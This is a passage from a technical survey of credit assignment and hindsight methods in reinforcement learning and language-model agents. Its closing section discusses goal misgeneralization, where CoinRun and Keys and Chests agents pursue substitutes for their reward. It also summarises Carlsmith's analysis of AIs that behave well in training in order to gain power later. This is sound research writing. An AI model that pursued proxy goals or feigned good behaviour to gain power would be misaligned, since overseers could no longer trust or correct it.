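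With synthetic returns, a standard agent called IMPALA solved several credit-assignment tasks that it could not solve otherwise. It also learned Atari Skiing, which many earlier agents had failed to learn because the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of the run. However, the comparison with those agents uses each agent's best training run, so it doesn't show how reliably the method works.

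The regression finds states that predict reward, whether or not they cause it. If a sign stands next to the key, agents that see the sign usually take the key, so the model may assign credit to the sign. The agent then receives a synthetic return for looking at it. A sum of separate contributions is also poorly suited to rewards that require a combination of events, such as finding both a key and a password.

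### Reading the action back from the outcome

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019), by Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, gives a precise measure of how much an action mattered. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and h(a|s, outcome) for the probability that it chose a, given the outcome that followed. The measure is the ratio

h(a|s, outcome) / π(a|s)

If the action had no effect on the outcome, knowing the outcome doesn't help infer whether the agent took that action, so the ratio is 1. A ratio above 1 means that the action made the outcome more likely.

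Suppose an agent chooses plan A a quarter of the time and plan B otherwise. Plan A succeeds 60% of the time and plan B 20%, so the overall success rate is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 30%. Half of the successes come from plan A (0.15 out of 0.30) and half from plan B. The ratio of each plan's share of the successes to how often the agent chooses it is 0.5/0.25 = 2 for plan A and 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 for plan B. Multiplying these ratios by the overall success rate gives 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and 0.67 × 0.3 = 0.2, the true values of the two plans.

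The general formula weights every later reward in this way:

q(s, a) = immediate reward + expected value of Σ γ^k × [h(a|s, s_k) / π(a|s)] × r_k

where s_k and r_k are the state and reward k steps later. The expectation runs over all episodes that pass through s, not only those in which the agent chose a, so a single episode can update the estimates for every action. The formula has no trace parameter, and with γ = 1 nothing in it shrinks with the delay.

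But as *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) notes, the agent usually has to estimate h from data, which is hard for early actions with small effects. The founder's two honest plans succeeded 14% and 16% of the time. If founders choose them equally often, 53.3% of successful companies used the better plan. Distinguishing 53.3% from 50% by two standard errors takes about 900 successes, which requires about 6,000 companies. Comparing the two success rates directly took about 5,000. Hindsight saves data only if the model of h can generalise, for example by learning from other decisions which kinds of action usually precede success.

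### Whether the reward would have come anyway

The ratio works badly when the outcome records the action. Suppose an agent presses one of four buttons at random, none of the buttons affects the reward, and the final screen shows which one it pressed. Given that screen, the probability of the pressed button is 1, so its ratio is 1/0.25 = 4, while the others have a ratio of 0. The pressed button gets four times the reward as credit, although it had no effect on the reward. These errors cancel over many episodes, but by then the method is no better than Monte Carlo learning. Many realistic environments record actions in this way, and a language model's own text records all of its actions.

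*Would I Have Gotten That Reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) introduced counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), which addresses this problem. According to *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), COCOA measures an action's contribution to a learned representation of the rewarding event rather than to the full state in which the reward arrives. In the example, the event is "received the reward", which is equally likely after every button, so all four ratios are 1.

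COCOA then subtracts 1 from the ratio, so an action gets no credit for a reward that would have come just as often without it. For plans A and B, this gives +1 and −0.33. Multiplying these by the 30% success rate gives +0.3 and −0.1, which are the advantages of the two plans. The method still depends on a learned model to estimate how the choice of action changes the chance of the reward, and on a description of the event that leaves out irrelevant details but keeps everything that determines the reward.

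Exact versions of these ratios track causes because the agent's own randomness determines which plan it tries in a given state, much like random assignment in an experiment. A language model's judgments about which steps mattered are not based on such an experiment.

### A model that rates its own actions

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the ratio to language models. Its method, HCAPO, uses the language model itself to estimate h instead of training a separate model. After an episode, HCAPO adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability that the model now assigns to each action it took. This step processes the existing text again without generating any more, and takes about 8% of the training time.

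The method divides each action's score by the average score of all actions in the episode and limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. It multiplies this ratio by the final reward, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, and normalises the result within the group. It then adds the normalised score to GRPO's advantage, counting negative scores in successful episodes as zero. Because the final reward is 0 in a failed episode, the method distinguishes between steps only in successful ones.

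With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. GiGPO, which compares attempts that reached the same observation, scored 90.8% and 72.8%, so the difference between it and HCAPO is within the noise. Tan and colleagues took the results for the other methods from earlier papers but used the same settings.

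HCAPO clearly improves on GRPO, but the gain may not come from better hindsight. The original ratio divides by the probability of the same action before the outcome was known. HCAPO instead divides by an average over other actions in other states. Suppose an episode has two one-word actions. The first is opening the only door, which has a probability of 0.95 with or without the outcome, so its true ratio is 1. The second is a real choice, and knowing the outcome raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.6, so its true ratio is 2. HCAPO takes the fifth root of the probabilities given the outcome, which gives 0.99 for the door and 0.90 for the choice. Dividing by their average gives ratios of 1.05 and 0.95, so the choice gets less credit than opening the door.

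The discount also has more influence than the ratings. It multiplies an action's score by a further 0.663 if the action comes eight steps earlier, so an early action with the highest possible rating still scores slightly below a later one with the lowest (1.2 × 0.663 = 0.796, against 0.8). Gaps can be much longer than this in ALFWorld, where episodes can last 50 steps. GRPO's part of the advantage still applies to early actions, but the added part favours late actions and short successes.

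This could explain why WebShop episodes shrank to about 5.8 steps with HCAPO, compared with 7.8 with GRPO. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to fewer redundant actions. They also varied the weight of the whole added term, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 72.8% without the term to 87.0% at full weight. They don't report a version that keeps the discount but sets every rating to 1, which would show how much the ratings contribute.

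They also count an action as redundant if the model gives it a probability of 0.9 or less after seeing the outcome. The share of such actions falls during training, which they take as evidence that the ratings identify noise. But training makes a model more confident in its usual actions, so this share would probably fall even if the ratings were meaningless.

Their appendix gives more direct evidence about the ratings. In a task that requires cleaning an object, the model readily rated the final cleaning as useful but sometimes gave low scores to walking to the right place or opening a cupboard, even though the cleaning was impossible without these steps. To correct this, they averaged each action's score with the next one's, which raised success on ALFWorld to 96.9%. But averaging moves credit back by only one step, so it would hardly raise the score of an essential action ten steps earlier.

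*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, makes the general objection that knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from causal contribution. If a model predicts that reading reviews leads to good purchases, telling it that a purchase went well raises the probability it assigns to reading reviews, whether or not the reviews made any difference. The rating then measures how well an action matches what the model predicts for a successful episode.

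### Citing the turns that mattered

In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) check the model's judgment against other attempts at the same task. They train agents that search through documents to answer difficult questions. When an agent condenses its text into a summary, the last line must cite the turns, usually two to five, whose findings were decisive. The agent writes most of these citations before it has an answer, so it can't fit those to a known outcome.

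The method then looks for matching turns in the other attempts. Two searches match if the documents they return overlap enough, and two page views match if they open the same document. GRPO's advantage for each turn is multiplied by a weight that depends on who else cited it:

| Cited turn | Weight |
|---|---|
| In a success, cited by at least two successes and no failures | 2.5 |
| In a success, cited by both successes and failures | 1 |
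| In a success, any other case | 1.5 |
| In a failure, cited by at least two failures and no successes | 1.5, falling to 1 during training |
| In a failure, any other case | 1 |

Uncited turns keep a weight of 1. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, Self-Credit raises the advantage of a turn cited only in successful attempts from GRPO's +1.73 to +4.33, and lowers the advantage of a turn cited only in failed attempts from −0.58 to −0.87. The weights don't depend on how early a turn came, so the method preserves GRPO's long credit horizon.

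Yin and colleagues tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with a fixed collection of documents. The best of the other methods was ECHO, which has the agent select turns to keep and credits those turns in successful episodes. A 32-billion-parameter model answered 47.0% of the questions with Yin and colleagues' method, 41.4% with ECHO and 33.3% with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model answered 40.6%, compared with 32.1% for ECHO and 27.7% for GRPO. The test set has only 83 questions, so the larger model's 5.6-point lead over ECHO amounts to about five questions.

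They also removed parts of the method:

| Version | 32B model (%) | 8B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 47.0 | 40.6 |
| Citations without comparing attempts | 41.0 | 28.9 |
| No extra penalty for repeated failures | 34.9 | 26.5 |
| Comparison applied to all turns, cited or not | 42.2 | 27.7 |
| Random citations | 38.6 | 32.5 |
| Summaries with equal credit for all turns (SUPO) | 36.9 | 32.1 |

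Using the model's own citations scored about eight points higher than using random ones at both model sizes, so the citations contain real information. But without the comparison between attempts, the smaller model did worse than SUPO, which gives every turn the same credit, apparently because the model's judgment alone was not good enough to train on.

The comparison is only a correlation, and a weak one when most attempts fail. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed and two attempts chosen at random cite an irrelevant turn. The chance that both failed, in which case the turn gets the extra penalty, is 12/16 × 11/15 = 55%. The chance that both succeeded is 5%. Yet removing this penalty did more damage than any other change. Yin and colleagues observed that without it, the smaller model searched excessively and didn't commit to an answer. The penalty may therefore help mainly by discouraging endless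 searching, and less by identifying mistaken searches.

The method also assumes that turns contribute independently to the result. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, because an agent can open a document only after a search has found it. If many failed attempts make the same necessary search but then open the wrong page, the search loses its bonus, while opening the right page still earns one. This is reasonable if nearly every attempt already makes the search, but it gives too little credit to a first step that is rare and difficult.

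To check the citations, the researchers compared the cited turns with those whose searches returned a document containing the answer. The larger model's citations scored 59.7 on F1, which combines the share of cited turns that were right with the share of right turns that were cited. Citing every turn would have scored 43.1. Finding the answer document is a good sign that a turn mattered, but this check gives no credit to a failed search that suggested a better query. A second check covers such turns by using a stronger language model's judgment. The citations scored 71.7 on it, compared with 60.1 for citing every turn, but the stronger model could find the same stories plausible.

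Neither Tan and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues tested whether the turns their models singled out had caused the successes. BrowseComp-Plus would suit this test because its documents don't change. Researchers could restore an attempt to just before a cited turn, make the agent do something else, and compare how often it then succeeds with how often it succeeds when an uncited turn is changed instead.

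## Hindsight relabelling and policies conditioned on outcomes

Redistributing credit requires some successes, and on a hard task an agent may have none. Hindsight relabelling avoids this problem by changing the goal after the attempt. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. An ordinary learner gets no reward and learns little, but the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

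Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) trains a policy and a critic that both take a goal as an extra input. After each episode, it stores every step with the original goal and again with goals the agent reached, recalculating the reward for each goal. This is possible because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds. The learning algorithm must be able to use data from a policy other than the current one, since the agent was pursuing a different goal when it collected the data.

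### One failed episode

Suppose the state is a row of five bits and each action flips one of them. The agent starts at 00000, its goal is 11111, and every step that doesn't end at the goal gets a reward of −1. It flips bits 1, 3, 3, 2 and 5, and finishes at 11001. With the original goal, all five rewards are −1, as they would be for almost any other sequence of five flips.

HER replays the same episode with 11001 as the goal, so the last reward becomes 0. The critic can now learn that flipping bit 5 at 11000 completes this goal, and temporal-difference updates carry that value back to the earlier steps. The critic can also learn that flipping bit 3 twice wasted two steps, because the agent was at 10000 both before and after.

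With 40 bits there are about a trillion states, so an agent exploring at random would practically never reach its goal. In tests by Andrychowicz and colleagues, a deep Q-network solved the task with up to 13 bits without HER and up to 50 with it.

They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, hit a puck so it slid to a target out of reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was at the target. A standard actor-critic method learned all three tasks almost perfectly with HER and none without it. For lifting, half of the training episodes started with the box already in the gripper. Rewards based on distance to the target didn't work, with or without HER. On a real robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after the researchers retrained it with small errors added to its simulated measurements.

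These episodes lasted 50 steps, and γ was 0.98, which gives an effective horizon of 50 steps. The experiments therefore show that relabelling helps when rewards are rare, but provide little evidence about very long delays.

### How the choice of goals sets a horizon

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four sources of substitute goals for HER: the final state of the episode, random later states of the same episode, random states from anywhere in the episode, and random states from all of training. Random later states worked best, with four or eight substitute goals per step, and were the only source that let the agent solve the sliding task almost perfectly. In a 50-step episode, a random later state is about 13 steps ahead on average, compared with 26 for the final state. They concluded that the most valuable goals are the ones the agent is about to reach.

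Many later methods draw the distance to the substitute goal from a geometric distribution, which picks a state k steps ahead with probability

P(k) = (1−γ) × γ^(k−1)

These are the weights of a discounted return, scaled to add up to 1. The share of goals more than 100 steps ahead is γ^100:

| γ | Average distance (steps) | Goals over 100 steps ahead | Goals over 1,000 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
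| 0.95 | 20 | 0.6% | practically none |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 90% | 37% |

To collect 1,000 examples with goals more than 100 steps ahead, a learner needs about 2,700 draws at γ = 0.99 and about 170,000 at γ = 0.95. Such distant goals are even rarer in real data, because no goal can be later than the end of its episode. The network could still learn from them if it had unlimited data, but with limited data it fits them badly. The sampling rule therefore limits the credit horizon even in methods that never discount a reward.

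Recent methods usually mix several kinds of goal. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trains its critic with the current state as the goal 20% of the time, a later state from the same recording, drawn from a geometric distribution, 50% of the time, and a random state from anywhere in the data set 30% of the time. At γ = 0.99, at most 18% of its goals would be states more than 100 steps later in the same recording. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) also favours near goals but allows distant ones.

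Choosing only distant goals also has a drawback. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) found that policies trained by imitation got worse at reaching nearby goals when their training goals were further away. The effect was milder for policies trained by reinforcement learning. The suggested explanation is that a distant goal provides little information about the next action. If you know where a robot will be in two seconds, you can guess which way it is about to turn, but knowing where it will be in an hour hardly helps. Geometric sampling could keep performance strong even when it included distant goals, probably because it also included many nearby ones.

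### Imitating whatever led to the outcome

Relabelling also lets an agent learn without a critic. If an agent in state s took action a and later reached g, a is an example of what to do in s when the goal is g. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) trains a policy to predict the action from the state and the goal, collects new episodes with that policy, and repeats. The method needs no value function or hand-written reward, but it explores mostly through the policy's own randomness.

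Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, do the same with returns in place of goals. They label every step in a set of recordings with the sum of the rewards that followed it, and train a transformer to predict the next action from these labels and the recent states and actions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an operator then runs the model by entering a desired return, and after each action the model produces, subtracts the reward received from the amount still wanted.

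In the delayed-choice task, when the agent waits, every step until the reward arrives is labelled 1, while taking the small reward is labelled 0.1. A model prompted with a return of 1 therefore waits, whatever the value of T, if the recordings include some waiting. The late reward reaches the first step in full in a single pass, so errors don't build up through a chain of estimates. Chen and colleagues report that their model matched or beat the best offline methods on Atari games, simulated robots and a task with a key and a door. However, the method has two weaknesses that methods with critics can avoid.

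### Joining two halves

Suppose a delivery robot has two recordings, one of it going from the lobby to the lift to the canteen, and another of it going from the garage to the lift to the roof. Someone then asks it to go from the lobby to the roof.

The recordings contain everything the agent needs to get from the lobby to the roof, but the training examples for a policy trained by imitation pair the lobby only with the lift or the canteen as the goal. Its training therefore doesn't determine what it does in the lobby when the goal is the roof. A Monte Carlo critic has the same problem, since no recording that started in the lobby reached the roof.

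A critic trained by temporal differences can join the two halves. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the critic learns from the second recording that the lift has a value of 1 when the goal is the roof. When it then trains on the step from the lobby to the lift with the same goal, the target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. This requires pairing a step from one recording with a goal from another, which is a reason to include random goals in the mixture.

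In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) use a similar five-state example to prove that some pairs of states and goals never occur together, even in unlimited data from the same sources, although a path connects them. Earlier tests had suggested that imitation could still join recordings, but Ghugare and colleagues found that in the popular maze data sets most of the test pairs already occurred together in training.

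Researchers built new data sets in which each recording stays within one region of a maze, and then tested journeys between regions. Decision Transformer and a simpler network, RvS, both performed poorly. Ten times more data hardly helped Decision Transformer, and adding layers had no effect. In another test, which used returns, the agent collected one key in one group of recordings and a different key in another group. The researchers then prompted the policy with the return for collecting both.

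Their remedy changes the goals in the data. For each step and a goal that the agent later reached, it finds another recording that passes close to that goal and replaces the goal with a later state from that recording. In the delivery example, the goal for the step from the lobby changes from the lift to the roof. This improved RvS on five of six mazes and raised success by a factor of up to 2.5 across all the experiments. The method needs a measure of how close states are, which is hard to find for complicated observations, although a simple distance between images worked surprisingly well. In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025), the imitating policy instead estimates the probability of reaching the goal and maximises it.

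The division between the two kinds of method is less clear than the delivery example suggests. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) point out that different recordings of realistic tasks almost never pass through exactly the same state. Any method therefore has to treat similar states alike, which a network might do without temporal-difference learning. They tested this with an agent that carries boxes around a small grid.

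In one test, agents trained only on moving boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent one, then had to move them to the opposite quarter. With one box, a temporal-difference critic did this almost perfectly, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. With four boxes, the temporal-difference critic's success rate fell to 0%. The agent often put a box down partway across, creating an arrangement it had never seen in training.

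In another experiment, training always started with one of three boxes already in place, and the test started with none. Most of the Monte Carlo methods did nearly as well on the test as in training. Enlarging the critic helped both Monte Carlo and temporal-difference methods, and it narrowed the gap between training and test performance more than switching from Monte Carlo to temporal-difference training did. Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that scale may matter more than the training method.

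This doesn't contradict Ghugare and colleagues, because their larger models copied actions, while the agents in the box tests chose actions using a critic. The box agents also collected 500 million steps of their own experience in a simple grid, so it isn't clear that scale would help as much when agents learn from a fixed set of recordings.

### Rewarding luck

The second weakness appears when the environment is random. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions that appear equally often in the recordings. The first always earns 1. The second is a gamble that earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The third is a worse gamble that never earns exactly 1.

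Take 1,000 recordings of each action. A return of 1 follows the safe action 1,000 times and the first gamble 500 times. A policy that imitates what preceded a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) = −0.17

The policy could have earned a reward of 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because it has learned the proportions correctly. The error comes from leaving out the 500 recordings in which the same gamble lost.

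Prompting the policy with a higher return can make this worse. Suppose the delayed-choice task had a third option, a lottery that gives a reward of 2 with a probability of 10% and nothing otherwise. A policy prompted with a return of 2 would always choose the lottery and get 0.2 on average, much less than the 1 it would get by waiting.

When a late outcome is mostly luck, imitating successes favours the better plan only slightly. The founder's two honest plans succeed 14% and 16% of the time. If founders choose them equally often, a policy that imitates the successful companies picks the better plan only 53.3% of the time. Repeating the process with new outcomes from the latest policy multiplies the odds of the better plan by 16/14 each round, so reaching 95% would take about 22 rounds of ten years each. An agent using a critic that had the correct success rates would pick the better plan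 immediately.

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, an imitating policy reliably achieves an outcome only if knowing that outcome gives no extra information about the environment's random events. A return usually doesn't meet this condition, but an average return can. Their method, ESPER, sorts the recordings into clusters that help predict the agent's actions but not what the environment does next. It then replaces each recording's return with its cluster's average and trains the policy on these averages. In the example, one cluster would contain the safe action, with an average of 1, and another would contain the first gamble, with an average of −2.5. A policy prompted with 1 then always takes the safe action.

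On this gamble, Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 at its best setting, and ESPER averaged 1.0. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, Decision Transformer won 57% of games and ESPER won 81%. Conservative Q-Learning, a standard offline method with a critic, matched ESPER on the gamble and won 70% of the 2048 games.

ESPER has to learn a model of the environment, and its clustering is sensitive to the training settings. It also needs enough recorded trajectories to estimate the average return of each cluster.

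Standard benchmarks hide the luck problem because they contain little randomness. On nine simulated walking tasks listed by Paster and colleagues, Decision Transformer averaged 63, ESPER 64 and Conservative Q-Learning 64. HER can also have the luck problem, even though it has a critic. If it replays a gamble with "won the prize" as the substitute goal only when the gamble succeeded, the relabelled data make success look certain. The steps stored with the original goal correct this only partly.

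### From near goals to far ones

Near goals are easier to learn to reach, so it would be useful if a policy trained on them could also reach distant ones. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call this ability *horizon generalization* and prove that it is possible under certain conditions.

Their proof uses policies that always choose the action that leaves the shortest estimated distance to the goal. The estimate d must satisfy the triangle inequality,

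d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

for any start s, waypoint w and goal g, so a detour is never shorter than the direct way. The distance from s to g can differ from the distance back, as it does on a one-way street.

Suppose such a policy acts optimally for every goal up to 10 steps away. A goal 20 steps away has a waypoint halfway along the best route. If the policy chooses the same actions for the far goal as for the waypoint, it reaches the waypoint optimally and is then 10 steps from the goal. Repeating the argument extends the range to 40 steps, then 80, and eventually to every goal the agent can reach.

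The proof assumes that the policy never fails at a near goal, wherever it starts. In practice it sometimes does, and its success rate falls each time the distance to the goal doubles. In a simple navigation task, Myers and colleagues measured the fraction of the success rate that remains after each doubling. It was about 0.5 for networks that use an ordinary straight-line distance between learned representations, and about 0.8 for CMD-1, a method with the triangle inequality built in. If these fractions stayed constant, a policy that always succeeded at 10 steps would succeed at 320 steps, five doublings later, 3% of the time with a fraction of 0.5 and 33% of the time with 0.8.

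They also define a policy's "reach" as the sum of its success rates over all distances, and show that this sum is infinite if the share is at least 0.5. A policy with infinite reach can still be unreliable at long distances. Even with a share of 0.8, the success rate falls to about 11% after ten doublings of the distance.

Myers and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals at most 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Several methods had some success beyond 10 metres, but none did as well as it had on closer goals. In a maze and with a humanoid robot, the success rate of the network with the triangle inequality built in usually fell less with distance than that of a standard network. In Bortkiewicz and colleagues' box tests, however, a similar network learned more slowly and did worse. They suspect this is because every route in their grid is equally long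 in both directions, so the network's extra flexibility did not help.

Training an agent only on near goals therefore doesn't strictly limit how far it can reach. But in all of these experiments the experimenters gave the agent the distant goal, so the results measure how well it pursues such a goal when told to, not whether it would pursue one on its own.

### Relabelling the failures of language models

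A language model can describe what a failed attempt did achieve, so relabelled goals no longer have to be positions or rows of bits. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) also lets the model rewrite the attempt. Its method, ECHO, shares a name with the unrelated method for search agents. After each attempt, the model lists goals it could have reached given what it saw, and writes a short plan for each. If it already has a plan for a goal, it keeps the shorter one. The agent stores the plans in its memory, and the model's parameters never change.

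In one example, the agent fails to pick up a grey key but passes a grey star on the way. ECHO stores directions to the star, which help if a later task requires the star. Hu and colleagues tested ECHO with GPT-4o in ten small worlds, each with four objects in four rooms. The agent got 16 requests per world and up to 64 steps for each, and the objects returned to the same places every time. ECHO earned an average reward 80% higher than a plain agent without memory and 42% higher than the next best method.

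Rewriting failures seems to explain most of this gain. A version that also kept the shorter of two plans, but stored plans only from successful attempts, did only slightly better than the method it was based on. The invented plans were usually sound. Given 40 of them to follow, the agent reached the goal 34 times, and only two of the six failures came from impossible steps.

The results were weaker on questions that required information from simulated colleagues. ECHO beat the plain agent and used about 1.6 fewer messages per question, but its accuracy was 4.6% below that of Reflexion, a method that has the model write notes on what went wrong. Remembering the locations of objects probably helps more when the next task is to fetch one.

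Other methods relabel failed runs to produce training data. *AgentHER* (2026) writes a new instruction that a failed run did satisfy. It keeps the run and its new instruction only if the run's observations support every factual claim in the instruction and two language-model judges are both confident that the run succeeded. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) runs the agent again on the relabelled task and uses the results to build a store of advice. This raised the share of successful runs in its data from half to about two thirds and improved success on all its benchmarks.

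*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) replaces the target in an arithmetic problem with the result the model reached. Relabelling only works if the failed attempt is a correct solution to another task in the same family, which is possible when the task is to reach a given number. If a model has to make 26 from 3, 5 and 7 and writes 3 × 5 + 7 = 22, it has found a correct solution for a target of 22. But if a model is asked for 17 × 24 and answers 398, changing the target doesn't make the calculation correct.

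Relabelling also fills the training data with things the agent can already do. If an agent fails a software task after 200 turns but finds the faulty file in the first ten, the relabelled example teaches it the much nearer goal of finding files. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains robot policies that follow written instructions, and relies on what the robot learns from relabelled examples transferring to the task it can't yet do. This should work best when the final task consists of steps that failed attempts also complete. The agent still has to learn from other attempts whether a step is useful. For example, a company that fails can still show an agent how to hire ten engineers, but the agent needs examples from other companies to learn whether hiring them was a good idea.

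## Whether a policy's motivations match its training horizon

When training ends, engineers usually discard the critic and keep only the policy. Training shaped the policy through a long series of small changes, each of which made some action more or less likely, without ever giving it the critic's values or the reward function itself. Whatever the policy now steers toward must come from those changes or from what the network had learned before them.

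Very different aims can produce the same behaviour in training. Suppose an agent trained on the delayed-choice task, with delays of up to 100 steps, always waits. An agent that doesn't discount would do this. So would an agent with γ = 0.98, which would stop waiting only at delays of 114 steps or more, and so would an agent that has merely learned to press blue buttons. The developer knows the training objective but can't tell from the training behaviour which of these agents training produced.

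### How much behaviour leaves open

Skalse and Abate (2025) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that this ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards an agent seems to pursue from its behaviour. In their setting, the observer knows the environment, the agent's discounting, and how the agent chooses actions based on their values. The agent takes each available action some of the time, but takes higher-valued actions more often.

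The observer still can't tell from an agent's choices whether it is impatient or just doesn't much want the late reward. Suppose an agent gives a reward one step away half the weight of an immediate one. It might value the immediate option at 6 and the late one at 10, which it discounts to 5. Or it might value them at 1.5 and 1, with the late one discounted to 0.5. The immediate option is ahead by 1 in both cases, so the agent takes it equally often. But without discounting, the agent should wait in the first case and not in the second.

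Skalse and Abate compare two ways of discounting that give the next step different weights. They show that in nearly every environment whose episodes must end, for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour under the first way of discounting but different behaviour under the second. Preferences inferred from an agent with one horizon are therefore too ambiguous to predict what an agent with the same preferences but a different horizon would do.

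Non-exponential discounting adds another problem, because the agent's preferences can change as time passes. In one example, buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising a step later gives −16, and enjoying the results a step after that gives +30. The agent discounts hyperbolically, weighting a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t). At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1, so buying the membership looks worthwhile. Once the agent has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent would rather go home.

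Such an agent's behavior depends on how it deals with its own inconsistency. It can stick to the original plan, buy the gym membership and then skip the gym, or decline to buy because it foresees that it would skip. An observer who sees it decline might conclude that it doesn't value fitness, although the same agent might exercise if it could commit itself. Only exponential discounting avoids such reversals, so an agent that counts the next several steps in full and ignores everything later can have them too.

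These theorems concern behaviour in a single known environment. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work on reducing the ambiguity by combining several environments, and a developer can do something similar by testing a trained agent in situations where the possible aims would lead to different behaviour.

### Pursuing the signs of progress

Sutton's mechanism reinforces whatever raises a startup's predicted chance of success. If winning customers nearly always raises it, a policy could learn to aim only at winning customers. Its motivational horizon would then be shorter than both the objective horizon and the credit horizon, even if every update was correct.

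Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested trained agents for this kind of mismatch. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the reward it trained on. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent's only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles on the way.

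In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, compared with an estimated 55.5% for an agent that ignores the coin and hits it only by accident. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent gets stuck or dies less often.

Langosco and colleagues also checked what the critic had learned by comparing its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no noticeable difference. So the critic had also learned a substitute for the coin.

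But the critic and the policy had learned different substitutes. The researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the wall at the end. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. A policy that sought the states the critic valued most would have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. A developer who kept the critic and inspected it would therefore have misunderstood what the policy was doing.

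CoinRun shows that a policy can learn the wrong aim when several go together in training, but it has little to do with delay. Another of their environments, Keys and Chests, is closer to the startup. The agent collects keys in a maze and earns a reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key led to a reward. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless.

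In the test mazes, the agent behaved as though keys were worth having for their own sake. It went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests. This earned no extra reward and lowered the discounted return by delaying the chests. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

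Picking up a key deserved credit in training because it raised the expected return, and better credit assignment would have reinforced it just as much. The network generalised wrongly from those updates. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier goal because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests. They didn't report the critic's value estimates in this environment, so the experiment doesn't show that the critic caused the fixation on keys. Training on Monte Carlo returns might have produced it too, since keys came before rewards under any method.

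More varied training can correct such aims. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another replication, in which training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level taught the agent to find coins anywhere. A maze task needed much more variety. The agent had learned to run to the upper right corner, where the cheese had always been, and it kept using the corner as a guide until training placed the cheese anywhere in quite a large region.

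For an agent that runs companies, the equivalent would be training on cases where a company gains customers and still fails. Outside a simulation, a developer has to wait for companies' actual outcomes to collect such cases.

### Goals that outlast the episode

A policy might also develop aims that extend beyond its training horizon. Joe Carlsmith (2023) examines this possibility in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether an AI might behave well in training to gain power later. An AI with such a plan has to want something beyond the current episode, so he asks where that goal could come from.

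Carlsmith argues that training puts direct pressure on a policy only over the span of time on which its gradients causally depend, which he calls the *incentivized episode*. If training runs from January to July, no update can reflect what an action causes more than six months later, so training never directly pushes the policy to take such consequences into account. The incentivized episode can also be much shorter than the training run. Carlsmith warns against assuming that it matches what engineers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation.

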